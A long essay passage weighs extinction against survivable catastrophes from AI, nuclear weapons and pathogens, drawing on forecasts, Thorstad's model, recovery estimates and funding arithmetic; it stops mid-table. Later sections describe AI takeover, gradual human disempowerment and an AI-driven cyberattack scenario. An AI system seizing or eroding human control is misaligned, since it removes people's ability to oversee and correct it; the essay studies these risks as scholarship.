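For nuclear weapons and pathogens, most of the expected deaths come from catastrophes that humanity survives. For AI, most come from extinction, even without counting future generations. That would change if AI catastrophes with survivors usually killed much more than the minimum of 10% of humanity. On the superforecasters' figures, expected deaths from the two kinds of AI catastrophe would be equal if those with survivors killed 22% of humanity on average.

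Someone who cares only about extinction would rank AI far ahead of nuclear weapons on the same forecasts. Counting all expected deaths makes the two nearly equal, with 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, and because many people now alive will have died of other causes by 2100.

Preventing catastrophes can justify a great deal of spending even if we count only people alive today. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue this using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than 10% of humanity. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. An American's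 chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures that includes vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of up to $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and work out the benefit to Americans as follows:

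1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting foreigners. Americans already alive would gain about 79% of the life-years saved, and that share alone is worth $510 billion. The main weakness is the assumption that the programme would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure as a low bar but do not derive it from evidence about the measures. The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points.

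The result also depends on how deadly the catastrophes are. If the same $400 billion instead reduced the risk of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, again by 0.1 percentage points, the discounted benefit to Americans would be about $117 billion, and the programme would fail the test. It would pass with a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a more reasonable estimate for their own programme.

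They object to using Bostrom's argument in politics, though they don't deny that future generations matter. The argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject such sacrifices. They expect cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of the same reduction, because the cheapest ways of preventing extinction also save many present lives. The two approaches differ more over nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%, so nuclear risk ranks higher when the priority is saving people alive today. Refuges for a small group of survivors rank lower, since they would save few people now alive.

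### Thorstad's formula

Thorstad challenges Bostrom's conclusion while accepting most of his ethics, including the value of future lives and the use of expected value. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model that Thorstad credits to Ord. In this model, each century has the same value, *v*, if humanity survives it, and no value otherwise. The risk of extinction, *r*, is also the same in every century.

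If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*.

Humanity's chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, so the expected value of the whole future is (1 − *r*)*v*/*r*. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

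*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* has cancelled out. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also likely to die out soon afterwards anyway. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it entirely is worth only one century.

In this model, a higher extinction risk doesn't raise the value of cutting the risk by a given proportion, and it lowers the value of cutting it by a given number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% per century but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%. People who think extinction is likely often take this as a reason to make preventing it the top priority, but the model doesn't support that reasoning.

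Extinction still matters more than a catastrophe with survivors. Suppose a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity destroys a tenth of one century's value, after which humanity recovers fully. Halving a 10% chance of this catastrophe would gain 0.005*v*, while halving the risk of extinction would gain 0.5*v*, a hundred times as much. But extinction no longer outweighs everything else by a factor of millions. The table shows how many times worse extinction is than this smaller catastrophe under different assumptions.

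| What counts, and how risky later centuries are | Extinction compared with losing a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 10 times as bad |
| Future centuries, with a 20% risk in each | 50 times |
| Future centuries, with a 2% risk in each | 500 times |
| Future centuries, with a 0.1% risk in each | 10,000 times |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, with no later risk | about 12.5 million times |

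Bostrom's figure depends on humanity surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that a small change in the chance of lasting that long requires an enormous change in the risk per century. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance would require the risk to stay below about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ expected lives would shrink to about 4 billion.

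Population trends might also reduce the number of future people. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, even without a catastrophe. In that case, the loss of future people from wars and famines could be within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. If later births stayed proportional to the number of survivors, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also prevent a tenth of all later births, and extinction would again be only ten times as bad. However, projecting fertility over centuries is very speculative.

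Thorstad also tests assumptions that favour Bostrom. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%. If every century is equally valuable, cutting the risk by 10% in all future centuries gains only five-ninths of *v* when the risk starts at 20%. The value of preventing extinction becomes astronomical only when the long-run risk is low.

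A high risk of extinction could also affect how people behave. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds, using an economic model, that this risk always makes people more impatient. In the model, people's own mortality also makes them impatient, but having children can at least partly offset that effect. Impatient people have less reason to spend now on a safer future.

### The reply that the danger will pass

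Bostrom's defenders can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Many of them believe humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. In this view, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it. If they survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall very low, so preventing extinction now would secure a long future.

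In Thorstad's version of this reply, the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. A 10% cut in this century's risk then has the following values.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

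If the risk stayed constant, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*. The reply therefore succeeds if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. With two dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.01% per century afterwards, extinction is about 80,000 times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so slightly reducing the risk this century adds little value.

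Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds they say little about how this would happen or why the risk would drop steeply. Settling other planets would protect people from natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI system or an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone on Earth might also reach a colony on Mars.

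Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather let others pay.

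He sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Many people who worry about AI would probably find this the most plausible route to lasting safety. But an authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could become a permanent dictatorship.

The reply holds even for someone who thinks the danger probably won't pass. Suppose they give a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table, where the cut is worth 160*v*, and a 99% chance to constant risk, where it is worth 0.1*v*. The expected value of the cut is then about 1.7*v*, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Thorstad's formula therefore damages Bostrom's argument less than it first appears to, at least for people who accept expected value when probabilities are small. People who distrust expected value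 in such cases have a good reason to give extinction much less extra weight.

### Survivable outcomes that could be worse than extinction

So far the comparison has assumed that human survival is good. People with suffering-focused ethics, who prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, think that some futures with survivors would be worse than no future at all. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes "s-risks" as risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. Such suffering might be a by-product of a large project, or powerful beings might inflict it deliberately.

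The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so someone who adds up happiness and suffering would probably call this future excellent. But it would contain more than a quadrillion unhappy beings for every person alive today. If no amount of happiness can make up for their suffering, extinction would have been better. The Center argues that, on this view, reducing s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) should take priority over reducing extinction risks, because preventing extinction makes a large future more likely without reliably making it better.

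This view can still give people reason to prevent catastrophes with survivors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that a pandemic, financial collapse or nuclear war would make further wars more likely. Hostile governments might then race to build advanced AI, and be less willing to compromise and less careful about the suffering it could cause. On this reasoning, someone who wanted only to reduce suffering might be more opposed to a catastrophe that left survivors than to one that killed everyone.

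In 2015 the essay's author became less hopeful that reducing catastrophic risks would serve this goal, because some disasters, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, seemed to have a significant chance of causing extinction and not just chaos. The author stopped supporting efforts to prevent existential risks other than AI, which was an exception because an AI system that wiped out humanity might go on to colonise space and spread suffering there.

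None of this implies that suffering-focused people should try to cause extinction. An attempt could fail and leave survivors in a violent world, and it would destroy any chance of cooperation with people who hold other values. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) compares mass suffering, extinction and the loss of future happiness, partly because measures against one of these risks can increase another. The disagreement with Bostrom is about whether happiness can compensate for extreme suffering, which better forecasts won't settle.

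### Whether risk analysts should take a side

Some critics argue that moral assumptions of this kind have no place in the analysis of risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the most influential in the field. It combines longtermism with total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being) and transhumanism (the belief that modified or digital successors to humans could have much better lives).

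Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this set of beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a much broader group than total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp also object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

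Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular beliefs may be true, but they worry that a small, well-funded group could use such beliefs to decide which dangers deserve attention, or to justify dangerous measures in the name of preventing extinction. They want researchers to study the ethics of extinction separately from its causes and likelihood, and more democratic ways of choosing policies.

A forecaster can estimate the chances of losing a tenth of humanity and of losing everyone without deciding how much worse extinction is. Anyone who ranks these risks for funding has to decide, and treating each death equally is also a moral choice. On the superforecasters' figures, AI and nuclear weapons rank almost level if only the deaths of people living at the time count, but AI ranks about five times higher if only extinction counts. Publishing the probabilities separately lets readers apply their own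 values instead of relying on a single ranking whose underlying values they can't see.

### How lay people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people would think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

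The main study had 1,251 British participants, and a second had 855 Americans. Each participant saw one of five versions. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
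| Participants read a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors eventually have a long and utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit correctly predicted how most people would answer. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the immediate victims and overlooked the long term. The zebra version supports this explanation, since people probably feel less for individual zebras. The sterilisation version is weaker evidence because its effect was not statistically significant in the American sample.

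The utopian version is the least natural test. It told participants that humanity would recover fully after losing 80% of its people and then enjoy a future "better than today in every conceivable way". That removed any doubt about recovery and about whether the future would be worth having, two of the main points in dispute. Even so, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans who answered the question didn't think extinction was the greater step.

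People who work to prevent extinction answered very differently. Of the 28 participants who named existential risk as their most important cause and gave the expected ranking, 24 thought the step to extinction was greater, even though the question didn't mention utopia. They may have chosen the cause because they already held this view, or they may have learned it from others who work on the cause.

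Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about it longer, partly because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. More recent experiments give weaker evidence that teaching people to reason about large stakes would change their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

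The researchers then tried to change these judgements. In one experiment, some of the 1,000 American participants first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants did not prioritise preventing extinction over healthcare, education and other social problems any more than the control group did. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. Most passed the practice questions, but the training did not change their priorities either.

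People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. In another American sample, extinction ranked sixth on average among eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

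## Could a catastrophe with survivors still ruin the long-run future?

A catastrophe that leaves survivors could permanently destroy humanity's prospects in four main ways. The survivors could die out within a few decades because they can't feed themselves or too few remain. They could live on but never rebuild an industrial civilisation. A second disaster could strike while they were still weak. Or they could regain all of today's technology, but under institutions and values so much worse that most of the future's value is lost.

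The non-recovery probability is the combined chance of these outcomes. Anyone who cares mainly about the far future needs an estimate of it before ranking survivable catastrophes against extinction.

### Beckstead's case for working on both

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued against the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so that only extinction matters for the far future. He associated this view with several groups working on existential risk. He agreed that the far future matters most, but concluded that funders should try to prevent both extinction and catastrophes with survivors.

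Beckstead multiplied the chance of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. Such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction, except perhaps in the case of AI, but he thought recovery was much more likely than not. He guessed that the product was in the same rough range as the chance of outright extinction.

Beckstead's doubt about recovery comes mostly from not knowing why progress happened. The historian David Christian told him that something like industrialisation was bound to come once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next. The economic historian Joel Mokyr said that it required an unusual scientific culture, which arose only in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that destroyed this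 culture might end scientific progress.

We can take little reassurance from history, because no modern civilisation has lost a tenth of its people. By the estimates Beckstead cites, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed at most 5% of humanity. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it struck in the fourteenth century, before there was rapid progress for it to interrupt.

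Beckstead also considered whether a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects, either by prompting people to prepare for worse ones or by delaying dangerous technologies until institutions had matured. He doubted the second effect because a catastrophe could set back institutions as much as technology, though he admitted this judgement would be hard to justify formally.

### The break-even point

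Suppose a catastrophe with survivors has probability *C*, extinction has probability *E*, and the non-recovery probability is *q*. The chance of losing the long-run future is *C* × *q* through the survivable catastrophe and *E* through extinction. The two are equal when

*q* = *E*/*C*.

If a survivable catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and extinction has a 0.5% chance, the two threaten the long-run future equally when the chance of never recovering from the catastrophe is 10%. If that chance is only 2%, the catastrophe contributes 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing the long-run future, a fifth as much as extinction. If it is 20%, the catastrophe contributes 1 percentage point, twice as much as extinction.

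Beckstead's exception for AI appears in the 2022 tournament forecasts. The table gives the break-even point for each cause, again with the extinction forecast subtracted from the catastrophe forecast.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe with survivors | Extinction | Break-even non-recovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 9% | 3% | 33% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 1.75% | 0.38% | 22% |
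| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 3.93% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Pathogens (superforecasters) | 1.79% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

If humanity had a 5% chance of never recovering from a survivable catastrophe, survivable nuclear catastrophes would matter more for the far future than nuclear extinction, while survivable AI catastrophes would matter much less than extinction from AI. Counting extinction alone, the superforecasters' figures make AI five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Adding survivable catastrophes with that 5% chance gives a long-run risk of 0.47% for AI and 0.27% for nuclear weapons, which makes AI less than twice as dangerous.

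This simple version uses one value of *q* for every survivable catastrophe, although a war that kills 95% of humanity is surely harder to recover from than a pandemic that kills 10%. The right value is an average over all possible death tolls, but forecasters have published very little about how likely each one is.

It also treats recovery as all or nothing. If survivors always rebuilt but the future was permanently 5% less valuable, a 5% chance of catastrophe would still reduce the future's expected value by 0.25%, half as much as a 0.5% chance of extinction. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* gives a more extreme case, in which a nuclear war lowers humanity's chance of ever settling other star systems by 51%. Someone twice as likely to prevent that war as to prevent an AI takeover that kills everyone should then work on preventing the war, because 2 × 0.51 is slightly more than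 1.

Extinction may not eliminate all of the future's value either, at least if AI causes it. In a comment on GiveWell's published copy of Beckstead's essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that an AI catastrophe is more likely to end humanity than technological civilisation, since the AI systems could continue that civilisation without people. How much is lost then depends on how valuable their civilisation would be.

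### Would the survivors die out?

The most detailed attempt to estimate whether survivors would die out is Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems for more than six months, and examines three cases.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
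|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Severe, with a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Severe, with a nuclear winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In each case, Rodriguez expects survivors to live on stored food and other supplies for a year or more while they learn to farm, fish and hunt. Not everyone would manage. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 well-equipped men all died after being stranded in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them already know how to live without industrial supplies.

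Very few people need to survive for humanity to continue. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed for enough genetic diversity, at 100 to 1,000. For example, about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. However, Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at a much higher number, somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors, because droughts, disease and failed harvests could wipe out such small groups.

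A toy calculation shows why she is optimistic about larger numbers of survivors. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but a 99% chance of dying out is harder to believe for groups that large.

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and that survivors everywhere might become too distrustful to cooperate. Even a 5% chance that a shared cause dooms all the groups would make the chance of extinction at least 5%, however many groups there are.

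The research behind these judgements is also thin. Rodriguez reports spending about an hour on whether scattered groups would find one another and about an hour on natural disasters. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes her as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on how humanity would fare after a collapse.

### Would they rebuild?

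It is harder to judge whether survivors would regain modern technology. Rodriguez addressed this question in a separate draft from 2019 and 2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. The draft considers a severe case in which people lose both industry and farming and have to start again as hunter-gatherers.

Farming would probably return. People invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that a stable climate was the main requirement. Industrialisation began independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. But British methods spread so quickly that no other region had time to industrialise on its own, so the single case doesn't prove that industrialisation was a fluke.

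Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to an industrial revolution. In the eleventh century, China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and rapidly growing iron production, but this growth stalled by the mid-thirteenth century. Optimists about recovery conclude that the conditions for industry arise fairly often. Pessimists can answer that neither society industrialized, perhaps because both lacked something rare that Britain later had.

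Rodriguez's estimates of recovery treat rebuilding as a race against natural extinction. If rebuilding takes *R* years on average, natural extinction takes *N* years on average, and both arrive at random, the chance that people rebuild first is

*N*/(*N* + *R*).

She takes two values for *N* from a study of how long humans have survived. The record of our own species makes it almost certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 per year. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000.

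| How long rebuilding takes | Chance of recovery if natural risk is 1 in 14,000 a year | Chance if it is 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the first time, about 300,000 years | 4.5% | 74% |
| Farming returns quickly, industry takes 500–30,000 years | 58% | 99% |
| Leftover tools and knowledge help: best case, 100–3,700 years | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |
| Leftover tools and knowledge help: pessimistic case, 1,000–33,000 years | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |

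The right-hand column is more plausible, because 1 in 14,000 is an upper limit on the natural risk rather than a best guess. If survivors can also use books, scrap metal and existing seeds, the chance of failure is at most about 3%. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models repeated collapse and recovery, adds that storing seeds and essential knowledge in advance can improve the odds.

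The table's main weakness is the assumption that survivors will always rebuild if they have enough time. A permanent obstacle would make the average wait far longer than any in the table. Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Small populations can also lose skills because each generation learns them imperfectly and few people are left to improve on what they were taught.

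These estimates apply only if civilisation collapses completely, which most global catastrophes might not cause. Even if half of humanity died, Rodriguez and most of the experts she consulted expected some regions to keep their power, water and food systems running. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, disagreed. Others who share his view point to industries' heavy dependence on international trade. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity probably wouldn't permanently change civilisation's course, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

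Suppose a nuclear catastrophe has a 20% chance of causing complete collapse, and collapsed societies have a 10% chance of never rebuilding. The chance of non-recovery is then 2%, just above the break-even point of 1.9% for nuclear weapons. If the chance of never rebuilding is only 1%, the chance of non-recovery falls to 0.2%, and the risk of nuclear extinction matters more than nine times as much as the risk of non-recovery. So the technical obstacles to rebuilding don't clearly support Beckstead's conclusion, and much of his case depends on how a catastrophe might affect politics and security.

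### Second disasters and worse values

Beckstead worried that a catastrophe could halt scientific progress but leave existing nuclear and biological weapons in place. If it killed a large share of the world's leading scientists, who work in relatively few places, research might stall for decades. During that time, people could still use those weapons. They might also build more, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War through a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of researchers.

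Disasters tend to come in clusters. Colin Rust noted in a comment on the essay at GiveWell that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. Forecasts that treat each hazard separately can miss this effect.

Survivors who rebuilt would also face some dangers again. A discussion of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* separates the chance of recovery from the chance of flourishing afterwards, and considers the formula (1 − *r*)ᴺ for the chance of success. Here *r* can stand for the risk in each dangerous period and *N* for the number of periods people must get through. Suppose the decades between the first nuclear weapons and today's technology carried a 20% risk of permanent ruin. Survivors set back to an earlier stage would have to run that risk again, which would reduce their long-run prospects by a fifth even if they were certain to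 reindustrialise.

Survivors might be more careful the second time, or less careful. Beckstead worried that they might live under authoritarian governments in a more violent world, and then develop advanced AI with less skill and caution than open societies would. He also feared that a culture hostile to tolerance and equality could permanently dominate the world.

The Black Death shows that mass death can improve conditions for survivors. Rust pointed out that labour became scarce in Western Europe, wages rose and serfdom declined. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains in income lasted less than a century. Beckstead replied that an event from before the era of rapid progress is weak evidence of what would happen to progress today. That is a fair objection to using the plague as evidence of resilience, but it also means that his own fears about values have no good historical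 test.

### Permanent losses without mass death

Advanced AI could ruin the long-run future without killing many people. A small group might use it to take control of a country or the world, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take back control. A 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship that destroyed half of the future's value would be as bad in expectation as a 0.5% chance of extinction.

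It is difficult to show that such a state would be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegating decisions to AI is not enough, because people may still have the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how all of these would fail.

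*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces human work, institutions can stop serving people without anyone planning it. The same could happen in culture as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. It could also happen in politics, where a state run by AI might be efficient but leave citizens no part in governing it. Citizens who tried to revolt would face AI-run security forces.

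The economic part of this process could eventually kill many people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to the loss of viable jobs, which could then leave people unable to afford what they need to survive.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as passive and assume that AI will spread similarly everywhere. Past technological upheavals provoked organised resistance, such as the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811–1812. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

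The objection casts more doubt on whether disempowerment would be global than on whether it could happen at all. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the Luddite revolts were often short-lived, and workers whose labour nobody needs would have less bargaining power than the Luddites had. Differences between countries are more promising, because a society that kept people in charge could preserve an alternative, but it would have to stay independent of richer or better-armed rivals that relied more on AI.

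Most historical examples of lock-in fall far short of a regime that nobody can ever remove, and no past regime has had the technology that might make one permanent. Jedlička describes how Britain settled a dispute over railway gauges by law in 1846, a choice that became costly to reverse once companies had built around it. Early decisions about how to train and govern AI systems could persist in a similar way.

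### Can smaller AI harms add up to collapse?

Many modest AI harms could also combine to cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken economies, governments and public trust. The harms spread between systems and reinforce each other, until a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse.

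She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and AI-driven surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and divided societies can't agree on how to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

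A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh proposes testing the hypothesis by monitoring how harms interact and by building simulations that researchers can check against historical data. A rising number of AI incidents would be weak evidence, since we would expect more incidents as more people use AI. Better evidence would be that harm in one area makes harm elsewhere more likely, or that societies take longer to recover from shocks of the same size. If recovery times stayed the same or fell while AI use grew, that would count against the hypothesis.

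Kasirzadeh considers the objection that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would overlook it. Her reply is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise a dangerous threshold before crossing it.

Jedlička's complaint about passive publics applies here too. He argues that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leaves out the political movements, laws and changes of opinion that could slow them. This is slightly unfair, since she allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička thinks public reactions could also lead to serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed.

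The last step, from collapse to permanent loss, has the least support. Critics point out that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most economies also recovered within a few years. Blackouts and regional wars would leave billions of survivors, many more than in the cases where Rodriguez thought extinction unlikely. Nothing in the scenario explains why those survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis that doesn't depend on this last step, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential.

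## How should effort be divided between AI risk and other catastrophes?

Even if AI is the greatest danger to humanity's future, the next dollar might do more good if spent on reducing another risk, because its effect also depends on what others have already funded.

### Diminishing returns

The first people to work on a problem usually choose the cheapest and most promising projects, so later spending achieves less. Analysts often assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of a field's total spending brings the same benefit. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the stakes divided by the money already spent.

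Suppose the stakes are three times as high for AI as for some other risk, but AI safety has received $30 million and the other cause only $1 million. If the value of the next dollar is the stakes divided by the funding so far, it is 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1, in AI safety and 1 ÷ 1, or 1, in the other cause. The next dollar then does ten times as much good in the other cause, even though AI is the bigger danger.

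AI safety should still get more money in total. The smaller cause's advantage shrinks as its budget grows, and disappears once spending is in proportion to the stakes. Someone dividing all $31 million from scratch would give $23.25 million to AI safety and $7.75 million to the other cause. A donor with $1,000 doesn't need to split it, because a gift that small hardly changes how much good the next dollar does in either field.

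Logarithmic returns can't hold for tiny budgets, because the formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. A new field may achieve nothing until it can afford a team or a laboratory. The example also assumes that money is equally effective on both problems.

How neglected a cause looks depends on how narrowly one defines it. Governments spend billions of dollars a year trying to prevent nuclear war, but by 2022 funders had spent less than $1 million on preparing to feed the survivors.

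### Emergency food compared with AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared AI safety with preparing to feed people when crops fail. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block much of the sun's light for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year's food. By one estimate, 90% of those who survived the attacks would starve if the sun were blocked for five years, assuming no aid or migration. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need little or no sunlight.

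The team built two versions of the model. Denkenberger chose many of the inputs for the first and took others from a survey of researchers. Sandberg chose the inputs for the second. The table shows the average inputs for nuclear war, and the last row is the product of the first four.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
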